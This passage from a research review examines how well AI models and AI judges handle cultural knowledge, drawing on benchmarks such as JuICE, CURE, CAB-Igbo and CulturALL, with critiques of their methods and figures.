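To look for a dominant worldview, Chang and colleagues tested whether metaphors written when no country was named were closer to the American metaphors than to each other country's. Of 20 comparisons, six showed this, two showed the reverse and 12 showed no clear difference, which is weak evidence of an American default. Three of the six also concerned death, including the comparisons with India and China. If nearly all the Indian metaphors are about one clay pot, almost any other set will be far from them, whether or not it is American.

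The clay pot also fits poorly with the idea of a translated worldview, because it is an Indian image rooted in Indian philosophy. It suggests the model knew something real about the culture but drew on very little of it. To show translation, the researchers would need to find the same underlying comparison in several countries with only the objects changed, such as success as climbing Mount Fuji in Japan and Sugarloaf Mountain in Brazil. They didn't classify the metaphors this way or compare them with human ones. Someone who asks only once for an Indian metaphor about death could still be very happy with the clay pot.

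### When a surface swap is enough

Some users want only the surface to change, because a deeper rewrite would make their tests less useful. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's arithmetic depends on the cultural setting has to keep the arithmetic in the problems the same. *Cultivar* (2026), a translation benchmark, prompts a model to replace the named entities in a pair of sentences but keep the grammar, tone and length as close as possible to the original.

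Changing the name and currency may also be all a teacher needs. In slides about their audit, Suchdev and Lovato show a problem in which Sarah buys apples at a market with dollars. In the Italian version, Sofia buys them with euros. They ask whether that is enough. For this problem it probably is, since Italians also buy apples at markets and nothing else in the sentence depends on the name or the currency.

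A swap fails when other parts of the text depend on the item replaced, as the egg hunt depends on Easter. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts tasks for AI agents to other languages, includes a question with several such dependencies. The original is about returning bottles for a reward during an American road trip. The Korean version needed Korean roads, metric units, a Korean recycling scheme and a new date when the rewards were available. A literal translation would still suit a Korean speaker living in the United States, who needs the American details.

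Familiar names may do little to help pupils reason. Suchdev and Lovato's slides cite a 1980s study of child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, who solved 98% of problems correctly while selling but only 37% of the same problems on paper at school. The two settings differed in almost every way, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of names, but changing a name on a worksheet would recreate very little of the market setting.

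The checks an adaptation needs also depend on its scale. India's national education council has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades into 22 languages. A teacher can check one adapted problem by reading it, but someone reading a whole series page by page won't notice if half the girls are called Sofia, so the publisher also needs to count the names.

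## Do AI judges notice cultural mistakes behind the right vocabulary?

Anyone who knows Eid can see that an egg hunt doesn't belong there. But few projects can pay local readers to check thousands of answers, so many researchers use AI judges instead. A judge could miss mistakes that local readers notice, and it could also give an answer extra credit for regional terms that add nothing. These are separate faults, since a judge might overlook what jasmine means in Java without rewarding the word. *JuICE* provides good evidence about missed mistakes but doesn't test for extra credit.

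### How people and models marked the errors

The researchers collected 1,050 answers of up to 400 words from their three 2025 models. The answers were stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The researchers collected 150 answers in English about each country, and another 150 in the country's main language for all but the United States. A model corrected the grammar before anyone looked for errors, so that simple slips wouldn't dominate.

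Two of the 44 native raters independently read each answer, marked the passages that seemed wrong and explained why. Two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Each rater then checked the passages that the other rater or the AI judges had marked, and an error stayed in the collection only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, each tied to a span, or stretch of text.

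Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the errors into two types for language, five for culture and one for faulty logic. Of the five cultural types, wrong facts are thin errors and the other four are thick.

| Cultural error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A fact about the culture is wrong | An American bus driver steps into the road and directs other buses by shouting |
| Incoherence | Real elements clash when combined | *Capcay*, an Indonesian stir-fry in sauce, fills a pizza cone meant for eating on the move |
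| Specificity | A custom applies too widely or too narrowly | Indonesia expects modest dress only at religious sites |
| Connotation | The symbolic or emotional meaning is wrong | The smell of jasmine promises peace in Java |
| Missingness | Essential context is absent | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, where beer with fried chicken is the norm |

The error types overlap. The bus driver example counts as a factual mistake, although the complaint was that the scene felt unrealistic. On a sample of 191 errors, the model's sorting agreed only moderately with people's (0.56, where 0 is chance), about as well as people agreed with one another (0.59). Results for a single type are therefore less certain than the overall results.

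A fact-checker would find nothing false in the Bangladeshi story set in a coffee shop instead of at a tea stall. In tests, two existing methods of checking answers both missed thick errors like this one.

One method uses a model to check whether an answer agrees with a documented custom. The model passed an answer about Korean desserts that said modern bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream, because this seemed to fit the documented custom that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. Korean annotators rejected the answer because no such desserts exist in Korea, which makes it a case of incoherence. Of the 210 answers checked this way, 98 passed, and these still averaged 6.1 errors, compared with 8.6 in the answers that failed.

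The other method looks up each cultural claim separately, so it can miss a term that is defined correctly but misused. One answer correctly defined *han* as a Korean feeling of collective grief and sorrow, and a web search confirmed the definition. But the answer used *han* to describe funerals, as if it meant mourning the dead, when it is a much broader historical sentiment. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim in a passage that people had marked as wrong.

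### Scoring a judge's search for errors

In the main test, an AI judge reads the question and the whole answer, then marks the errors in each paragraph. Two readers rarely mark exactly the same words, so the researchers measure how far their spans overlap:

overlap = words that both marked / words that either marked.

In one story, the agreed error is the nine-word phrase "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks only the last four words has an overlap of 4/9, or 0.44. A judge that marks only "peace" has an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. An overlap above 0.2 counts as finding the error, so the four-word span counts and the single word doesn't.

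The judge's reasons don't count under this rule. A judge that marked the phrase because "harbinger" sounds stilted would still get credit for spotting the misuse of jasmine. To choose the threshold, the researchers had another model compare the explanations as well as the spans. A threshold of 0.2 matched that model's decisions most closely, and the match was good but not perfect.

Precision is the share of a judge's marked spans that match an agreed error, and recall is the share of agreed errors that the judge finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The table shows the six best of the ten main judges, all available by May 2026.

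| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The best judge missed almost half the errors, and more than half the spans it marked matched no agreed error. Its true precision is probably higher, because a real error counts as a false alarm if nobody else confirmed it. The Gemini and GPT judges may have an advantage, since earlier models from both families helped to find the errors. On the errors that people had found, no judge's recall was above 0.48.

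Recall was lower for thick errors. Across the six judges in the table, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies, 0.25 to 0.55 for connotation, 0.28 to 0.47 for specificity and 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context.

The scoring may partly explain the figure for missing context, because an omission has no obvious location. One reader might mark the soda and another the whole description of the bar. In a simpler test, where judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, recall for missing context was 0.10 to 0.31. This avoids disagreements about which words to mark, but the judge still has to choose the right sentence. A judge that correctly described a whole story as too generic would get no credit in either test.

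The simpler test also shows how overall accuracy can hide missed errors. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but found only 24% of the faulty ones. The published figures imply that about 18% of the sentences were faulty, so a judge that never reported an error would have been about 82% accurate.

### A different mixture of errors

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. The researchers take this as a sign that people are more sensitive to errors of interpretation. But the percentages are based on very different numbers of errors. Before checking, Gemini marked an average of 4.9 errors per answer, GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, and people marked 2.3.

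Multiplying the shares by these averages gives roughly 1.9 thick errors found per answer by Gemini, 0.8 by GPT-5.1 and 1.1 by people. If the human average is per person, two people together could have found up to 2.1. So Gemini may have found about as many thick errors as the people did, along with far more thin ones, while GPT-5.1 probably found fewer thick errors.

People accepted at least 84% of the AI judges' findings in every combination of country and language, but only 64% to 87% of another person's findings. This suggests that the judges noticed many real problems that people had overlooked. The acceptance rates may also overstate the judges' ability, because it's easier to accept an error that comes with an explanation than to spot it unaided. Every judge missed more than half of what people found for themselves, which is the clearest evidence of a gap, though another person would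 have missed some of it too.

The mix of errors also affects comparisons between countries. Averaged over 14 judges, F1 was lowest for the American answers (0.21) and highest for the Bangladeshi answers in Bengali (0.42). Thick errors made up 69.7% of the errors people found in the American answers but only 36.1% in the Bengali ones, which contained many ordinary language mistakes. The higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that the judges understand Bangladesh better.

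The human standard also has limits. The researchers recruited mainly through universities. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were 24 or younger, and 13 of the 14 from Bangladesh were men. Older readers might have objected to other things. Requiring everyone to agree makes the collection more reliable, but it excludes any passage that members of the culture disagree about. They seem especially likely to disagree about tone or symbolism.

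### Telling the judge what to look for

Judges might miss thick errors because their instructions don't explain what to look for. The researchers tested this with Gemma 4 31B by adding example paragraphs and definitions of the error types to its instructions. F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441, less than the typical variation between wordings of the same instructions.

F1 changed little because recall rose from 0.340 to 0.385 while precision fell from 0.598 to 0.521. Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5). Using only examples of thin errors lowered recall for four of the five thick types (counting tone as thick), so the kind of example matters.

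On average, guidance raised recall for thick cultural errors by 12 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 in Gemini 3 Flash, while F1 fell slightly in both. That tradeoff might suit a project where people check every flagged passage, because they can quickly dismiss a false alarm, while a missed error reaches the reader. But if a judge subtracts a point for every passage it flags, guidance could make the scores less accurate.

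### Grading with an answer key

Vo and Koyejo (2026) report a more favourable result in *CURE*. They had ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3, respond to everyday situations and explain their reasoning. GPT-5 then graded the responses on four measures, each applied to a different set of questions.

| Measure | What the response must do | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
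| Coverage | Include every essential part of a norm | The documented norm |
| Specificity | Give the norm of a subgroup, such as a religious minority | The subgroup's norm |
| Connotation | Explain what a symbol means and apply it to the situation | A description of the symbol |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | All three |

Three trained annotators graded 400 of the responses using the same instructions. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the measure, and the correlation was highest for connotation. This last result seems to contradict the finding that judges often miss connotation errors, but the two studies used different tasks.

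A correlation shows whether a judge gives higher scores to the responses that people also score higher, but not whether it found each error. If people find two, four and eight errors in three answers, and a judge finds one, two and four of them, the correlation between their counts is 1 even though the judge missed half the errors. That judge would do very well at choosing the better of two models, but not at finding the errors to correct in an answer before someone reads it.

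The judge in *CURE* was also given much of the relevant cultural knowledge. With a note explaining that the sudden smell of jasmine suggests a spirit, a judge can fairly easily decide whether a response conveys that meaning. The judges in *JuICE* had no such note and had to notice, within an answer of several hundred words, that jasmine was a problem.

The human graders probably relied on reference material too, because the situations came from as many as 145 countries and the three graders couldn't be native to all of them. So the correlations show that GPT-5 applied a written standard much as trained graders did, but not that it would agree with local readers.

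Even with this help, GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 responses. Of these disagreements, 38% came from fine distinctions between subgroups and 24% from GPT-5 confusing length with coherence. Vo and Koyejo then adjusted the coherence scores for length, which raised that correlation from 0.75 to 0.81. The improvement may be smaller on new responses if they measured it on the same ones that had revealed the problem.

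Two other studies support the view that judges do well with a reference. For *The Culture Within*, three annotators labelled whether 65 responses matched a documented norm, and they agreed with a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge on about 86% of the labels. Most disagreements arose because the judges were stricter. In *VideoNorms* (2025), a test of how well AI systems recognise norms in videos, experts checked GPT-5's grading of 100 responses for the United States and 100 for China and found five and six mistakes, respectively. *VideoNorms* attributes this to the task being easy, since the judge only had to compare each response with reference evidence.

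### Five communities, five levels of agreement

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses local readers' ratings as the standard for judging 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, written by seven models for five African communities. Nineteen native raters scored the stories for their own community from 0 to 100. Five AI judges (GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) used the same scale, with no reference norms or examples from the communities.

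| Community | Native raters | Agreement among raters | Correlation between judges and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | Moderate | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | Good | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | Moderate | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | Poor | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | Moderate | 0.26 to 0.40 |

The judges' scores matched the Luo raters' scores closely but the AmaXhosa raters' only weakly. With about 40 stories and two raters, the AmaXhosa correlations are imprecise, and none was clearly different from zero after correction for the number of tests. The Xichangana raters gave nearly all their stories low scores, which leaves a judge few differences to detect. But neither the small sample nor the narrow range of scores explains why all five judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points above the raters' average of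 24.5.

In group discussions, raters complained of "forced insertion", meaning a correct local term in an otherwise generic story. One Kikuyu name seemed "thrown in" because everything around it belonged to other cultures. In another story, the model had turned *umxhentso*, a traditional AmaXhosa dance, into a food, which one rater called "very AI". These complaints don't establish that local words fooled the judges.

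The Xichangana complaints were different. Raters objected to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian and to a patient who wore a hat in hospital, which is disrespectful there. One rater found no cultural markers in a story. If the stories had few regional terms, those terms are unlikely to explain the high scores. The judges may have missed these problems, or they may avoid low scores in general.

Some evidence suggests that judges avoid low scores. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, on questions of taste and suitability about 626 AI-generated pictures. Only 6% to 16% of the judges' ratings were a 1 or 2 out of 5. On the 213 pictures that American raters scored at 2 or below, the judges scored that low at most 24% of the time. But this tendency can't be universal, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi scored the Kikuyu stories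 14 to 16 points too low.

Lee and colleagues also show that whether a score is "too high" depends on who sets the standard. Americans often associate convenience store food with poor quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Five American and five Chinese raters agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the groups was −0.12. The researchers had chosen many pictures to divide the two groups, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the two countries disagree in general. On the Chinese pictures, the judges were off by 0.9 points on average compared with the Chinese raters and by 1.8 compared with the Americans, so a researcher who recruited only in the United States would find them much too generous, while one who recruited only in China would find them fairly accurate.

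### Do added words raise a judge's score?

A researcher could test whether regional terms raise a judge's score by adding them to an answer and keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with cultural scores. Sahoo and colleagues only suspected such an effect in their judges. *JuICE* can't show whether it exists, because its judges look for errors and don't give an overall score.

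The closest experiments come from research on search engines, where AI judges rate how relevant a passage is to a query. In 2024, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues inserted search queries into strings of 100 random English words (*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, 2025). The passages were nonsense, so the correct score was 0 out of 3. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant. More detailed instructions reduced these errors, and GPT-4o made few of them.

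GPT-4 made these mistakes even though, overall, it agreed with human judges about as well as people agreed with one another. So a judge can pass the usual check of agreement with people and still be misled by matching words. This weakness isn't universal, though. In a test of two relevance judges described in *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), inserted queries and keywords had little or no effect.

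Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested words and meaning separately in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the judges had rated irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence said that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger, which answers the question without using its words. Another said only that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. A third repeated the query.

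Most of the four small open models tested gave a 1 or 2 out of 3 to passages that were irrelevant except for one sentence answering the query, which seems reasonable. Gemma 3 4B gave similar scores when the sentence contained only the query's words rather than an answer, and rated most passages perfectly relevant when the sentence repeated the whole query. Qwen3 8B mostly gave 0 to passages with only the query's words, and both it and Mistral 7B handled the repeated query fairly well.

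Something similar could happen with cultural scores. If a judge's instructions name Korea, *hanbok* and *kimchi* might serve, like the query's words, as easy signs that an answer suits the request. The comparison is loose because an inserted query repeats the judge's instructions exactly, while a regional term is only associated with the country. The results also vary too much between models to predict how any particular judge would grade a story about Seoul.

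Instructions for scoring cultural quality may themselves reward regional terms. To pass the connotation measure in *CURE*, a response must explain the symbol correctly and include "culture-specific elements". Ochieng and colleagues' scale gives 0 to a story with no recognisable cultural markers and up to 20 to one that mentions them without integrating them. A judge that raised a generic story from 0 to 15 because someone had added a Kikuyu name would be following its instructions, but if it raised the score to 60, it would be mistaking the name for cultural fit.

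## Can a model explain and apply the culture whose words it uses?

A single grade for a story combines its use of local names with everything else it gets right or wrong. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by setting tasks that give no credit for local names alone. They can ask a model to explain a custom, or to do something that depends on it, such as choosing the right unit of measurement or telling a host what to do with a gift. In these tests, models are better at recognising customs than explaining them, and they do not always apply the cultural knowledge they have. The size of each gap depends heavily on the test's design.

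### Choosing an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* reports the widest gap, using its benchmark, CAB-Igbo. Igbo speakers and a linguist checked the benchmark's 296 questions, which cover kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Others ask why a family may bury a child without mourning rites, and answering them requires some knowledge of *ogbanje*, children who are thought to die and be reborn repeatedly.

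Each question comes in two versions. The multiple-choice version has three wrong options, each based on a particular misunderstanding. Of the 888 wrong options, 292 assume Western norms such as individualism, 256 describe a custom only superficially, 174 substitute a Yoruba or Hausa practice, and 166 rely on generalisations about Africa as a whole. In the open-ended version, the model has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

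A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 of the questions. The researchers asked eight models each question three times, once in English, once in Igbo with English instructions and once entirely in Igbo, for 177 answers per model. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation in only four answers (2.3%). Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better than the rest, choosing the right option 97.2% of the time and explaining it correctly 26.0% of the time. No other model explained more than 4.5% of its answers correctly.

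The table shows that fluency had little to do with knowledge. The multiple-choice figures cover all 296 questions in English, and the two grades are averages over the 177 explanations.

| Model | Multiple choice, in English | Language quality (out of 2) | Knowledge (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 1.94 | 0.07 |
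| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, returned so many empty answers that its scores are hard to interpret.

GPT-4o mini's perfect grade for language includes its answers in Igbo. Those answers use the community's own words throughout, which is about as much local vocabulary as an answer can have, yet the linguist found almost no correct knowledge in them. Switching to Igbo made most models' language worse and left their knowledge unchanged. Gemini's knowledge grade, however, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the question and the instructions were in Igbo, so it may have learned things from Igbo text that it doesn't use when asked in English.

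### How much of the gap is real?

The multiple-choice questions look too easy in English. Even the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models got at least 96% of them right, although their explanations almost always scored 0. One question is about a proverb meaning that people share first among the extended family and then within the household. Its "Western" option describes strictly equal individual portions and "absolute egalitarianism". A reader who had never heard of the Igbo could reject that as an unlikely moral for a proverb. Testing models on the options without the question would show how often such clues are enough to find the answer, but the paper reports no such test.

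The open-ended questions may have the opposite fault. The researchers say they asked exactly the same question in both versions, and one of their samples asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death. If they kept that wording but removed the options, a model had to guess which aspect of a good death the question was about, and a sensible answer about another aspect could count as wrong.

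The linguist gave surprisingly few middle grades. The scale was 2 for a completely accurate and specific answer, 1 for a partly accurate or superficial one, and 0 for a completely wrong one. The published averages imply that GPT-4o mini got a 2 four times, a 1 three times and a 0 for the other 170 answers. Gemini got only two 1s. Explanations of customs are usually right in some respects and wrong in others, so one would expect many more 1s. The instructions may have contributed by telling annotators to choose the lower grade when in doubt.

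The linguist also graded each answer for richness, and this grade matched the knowledge grade in all 1,415 answers. The researchers argue that an answer can't be rich if it is wrong. That explains why wrong answers scored 0 on both, but not why no accurate answer was brief enough to score 2 for knowledge and 1 for richness. It seems more likely that the linguist made one judgment and entered it twice. The fourth grade, for how well the answer suited the situation, also adds little, because every model's average is within 0.02 of the midpoint between its average language and knowledge grades.

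These problems make the 2.3% an unreliable measure of how much GPT-4o mini knew, but the grades still have some value. The linguist didn't know which model had written which answer and marked 46 of Gemini's answers fully correct, so the other models' low grades didn't come from a refusal to give any model credit.

The same doubts apply to the study's AI judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 answers from the other seven models and gave them an average of 0.574 for knowledge, while the linguist's average was 0.054. The two agreed closely on language quality. The researchers conclude that the judge is too lenient about cultural depth, which fits the finding in *JuICE* that judges miss thick errors. But an average of 0.054 means the linguist gave at least roughly 95% of the answers a 0, and a second native rater might have given many of them a 1. Because the study had only one human grader, its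 scores cannot distinguish a lenient judge from a strict linguist.

*The Culture Within*, a larger experiment, found a smaller gap. It uses 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the documented norm, the host should put it aside and open it later. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B either chose between two courses of action or gave open-ended advice, which two AI judges checked against the norm.

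| Model | Right choice, no country named | Right choice, country named | Right advice, no country named | Right advice, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 75.9% | 87.3% | 51.9% | 74.5% |

When the prompt named the country, the models picked the right behaviour in multiple-choice questions 13 to 21 percentage points more often than they recommended it in open-ended advice. Some of that gap comes from the format, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Llama chose correctly in 69.9% of cases even when the prompt left the country out, so most of its multiple-choice score did not depend on knowledge of a particular country. Naming the country raised its accuracy by 6 points in multiple choice and 15 in advice, which makes open-ended advice the better test of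 whether a model uses its knowledge of a place.

These results make it likely that multiple-choice scores overstate what models can produce unaided, though by much less than the Igbo figures suggest.

### The right unit for the person asking

Miao and colleagues ran an experiment in which users hint at their country and then ask about a picture. Its advantage is that a program can check the unit of measurement in the answer, whereas free-form advice still needs a human reader or an AI judge.

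The hints are incidental details in ordinary conversation. In one exchange, a customer asking about a thermometer gives a name and phone number, such as James and (302) 555-0182 or Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78. In another, the user has read about an old tractor in *The New York Times*, *Le Monde* or *People's Daily*, gives the date it went into production in the local format, and asks how fast it goes. The model must reply with one number and one unit.

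In this format, a model can't make a wrong answer correct by adding regional words. If it greets Antoine in French and mentions the Tour de France but gives the temperature in Fahrenheit, the answer is still wrong. The correct temperature unit usually isn't a regional term either, since nine of the ten countries in the study use Celsius. Prices are different because "shekel" and "rupee" are tied to particular countries, so a simple association between a country and a word might be enough.

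The models chose the right unit much less reliably than they named the country, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. The units didn't match the country even when there were no hints. Of the models that guessed a country, most guessed the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans don't generally use.

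Raw accuracy is hard to interpret here. By my count of the published conversations, a program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. With no hints, the models were right only about 30% to 60% of the time, which is puzzling if they leaned so heavily towards metric. Comparing the same model's performance under different instructions is more useful.

The instruction to work out the user's country first closed most of the gap in the larger models. Letting a model think before it answered also improved its choice of units, though by less.

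The smaller models still lagged after the same instruction. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for a step that linked the country to the unit with a word such as "so" or "therefore". With the instruction, that step appeared in 93% of cases for the largest Gemma model and 3% for the smallest. The search missed links made without such a word, but that alone cannot explain so large a difference. Llama 3.2 did poorly even when the user stated their country, so it may not have associated the countries with the right units.

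The instruction to consider the user's country also makes the test easier, because the model no longer has to infer that the country matters to a question about a thermometer. It only has to identify the country and recall a fact. A real user is unlikely to add that instruction.

People also sometimes fail to adapt to a foreigner's units. The researchers recruited annotators who had lived in each country and had them answer in the chatbot's place. The annotators gave the right unit in 91.2% of the conversations with hints pointing to the country they had lived in, but in only 75.0% of those with American hints, which the researchers had mixed in as a check. These figures leave out annotators who got most of their answers wrong, so they probably overstate how well people do.

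Some local annotators answering for Japan and South Korea gave the size of a room in *jō* and *pyeong*, traditional units that are still in everyday use. They used these regional terms because the question called for them, but the models never produced them.

Units are among the most rule-like parts of culture, so they test whether a model can apply cultural knowledge but reveal little about how deep that knowledge goes. The researchers also tested vaguer language, such as whether a clock shows "afternoon" or "evening", and whether a basket holds "some" eggs or is "half" full. Cultural hints changed the answers, but the changes don't look like cultural knowledge. For Gemini, a single hint changed "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries.

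### Indian festivals in somebody else's prose

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) asked 115 people in India to write four short texts, one each on their favourite food, festival and public figure, and one asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Sarvam-M is a 24-billion-parameter model that an Indian company had trained further for Indian languages.

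Without any instruction about the user, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When told that the user was Indian, the model made only Indian first suggestions, but the prose around them hardly changed. It described food as having "spices that tell a story" and festivals as vibrant and joyful.

The finished texts hardly changed either. The researchers measured each one's average similarity to texts people had written on the same subject without AI. The average was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. After the instruction, the foods and celebrities Sarvam-M mentioned went from mostly foreign to entirely Indian, but the similarity rose only to 0.578.

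This is some of the most direct evidence that regional terms can increase without much else changing, but it has weaknesses. Participants could ignore a suggestion, and someone who loves *biryani* would write about *biryani* whatever the model proposed. The paper also doesn't report how similar the unaided texts were, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement there was. The researchers also decided which descriptions were generic or exotic.

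Their examples are still persuasive. Sarvam-M wrote "naan bread" and "namaz prayers", although naan is a bread and *namaz* means prayer. Those phrases suit a foreign reader, but the writer was an Indian describing their own life. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. Like the egg hunt at Eid, the barbecue is the wrong activity for the festival.

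### Values and manners

Agarwal and colleagues also compared six models built for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-3.1-24B, on questions that don't depend on local names. For opinions they used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. If *Sim* is the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1, a model's tilt is

tilt = (*Sim*(model, India) − *Sim*(model, US)) / (1 − *Sim*(India, US)).

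Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.5 with India's and 0.6 with America's, and the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. The tilt is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2, or a fifth of the way from neutral to fully American. Sarvam-M's average tilt was −0.22. The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4o, and none of the other 11 models leaned reliably towards India when asked the questions as originally written.

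The survey comparison is less clearly a test of understanding. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans called it somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M put 98% of its answer on "very bad". That doesn't match the American answers well either, since only 63% of Americans chose "very bad". A model could know exactly what Indians told the survey and still give its own view when asked for one, and many people would want it to. A better test is to tell the model to answer as an average person in India. That instruction moved the Indian models' tilt by only 0.02 on average, which suggests they couldn't reproduce Indian opinion on request.

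Questions about manners avoid this problem because they ask about a custom, not the model's opinion. In one, a guest in India passes the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians would consider disrespectful. Mistral-3.1-24B correctly answered that this wasn't acceptable, but Sarvam-M, built from a Mistral model, answered that it was. When the question gave only the country, the Indian models averaged 49.1% on American manners and 38.6% on Indian manners, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

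On the Indian questions, Sarvam-M scored 35% and Mistral 61%. There were only 29 questions, so the difference is seven or eight answers. The researchers counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to culture. But that rule should also have lowered Sarvam-M's score on American manners, where it did 4 points better than Mistral. Training a model further on Indian languages can, it seems, make it worse at Indian manners.

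The results for factual knowledge are less convincing. All the models did better on 20 questions about American culture than on 46 about Indian culture, but the two sets may not have been equally hard. The paper also reports that Sarvam-M scored lower than Mistral on the Indian questions, 79% to 81%, and marks this difference of about one question as statistically significant. It can only be significant if the researchers counted the 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence.

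### Everyday tasks that need local facts

Knowing the rule about left hands is enough to answer the question about the salt, but many real requests need several facts at once. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 such tasks from 51 countries and regions, in 14 languages. One sample, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. The answer depends on which festival is near, how people celebrate it and what different flowers symbolise. The model must answer in as few words as possible, so here too it gets no credit for local colour.

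The highest published score is 44.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Without search, Gemini scored 37.9%, GPT-5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4 36.7%. These models were among the leaders in August 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

The benchmark shows where models fail, but its scores don't measure how often they fail at everyday cultural tasks, because the researchers selected for hard questions. They tried each draft question on three older models, and if more than one model got it right, annotators tried to make it harder. For example, annotators might replace Hong Kong with a hiking trail there, or combine the entry rules for two places in one question. Finally, the researchers dropped every question that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly.

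These results contrast with the experiment on units. Setting GPT-5 to reason harder raised its score only from 37.2% to 37.6%, whereas giving Gemini a search engine added 6.6 points. A model mainly needs to apply a fact that everyone knows, such as France's use of Celsius, but thinking for longer won't supply an obscure one. The contrast isn't perfect, because Gemini also gained about 5 points from a larger allowance for reasoning.

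Some of the questions may reflect a visitor's view. The researchers looked for material about each place mainly by searching the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in Chinese, then had GPT-4o translate the posts and draft questions from them. Posts in Chinese about Spain or Morocco are likely to come from travellers and migrants. The annotators for Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages, and the Japanese annotator had lived in Japan for a year. Japanese was among the hardest languages for the models, but any error in the answer key could have been counted as a model's error.

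The language of the question affects scores, but in no consistent direction. Translating the tasks into English lowered Gemini's score from 44.5% to 36.4%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *CultureScope* that GPT-4o did better on Spanish culture in English (87.5%) than in Spanish (76.1%), while Qwen3-8B did better on Chinese culture in Chinese (89.3%) than in English (79.6%). They generated their questions separately in each language, so some of the differences they found may come from the questions.

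### What researchers find inside the models

A poor answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Researchers can look for the knowledge in the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text.

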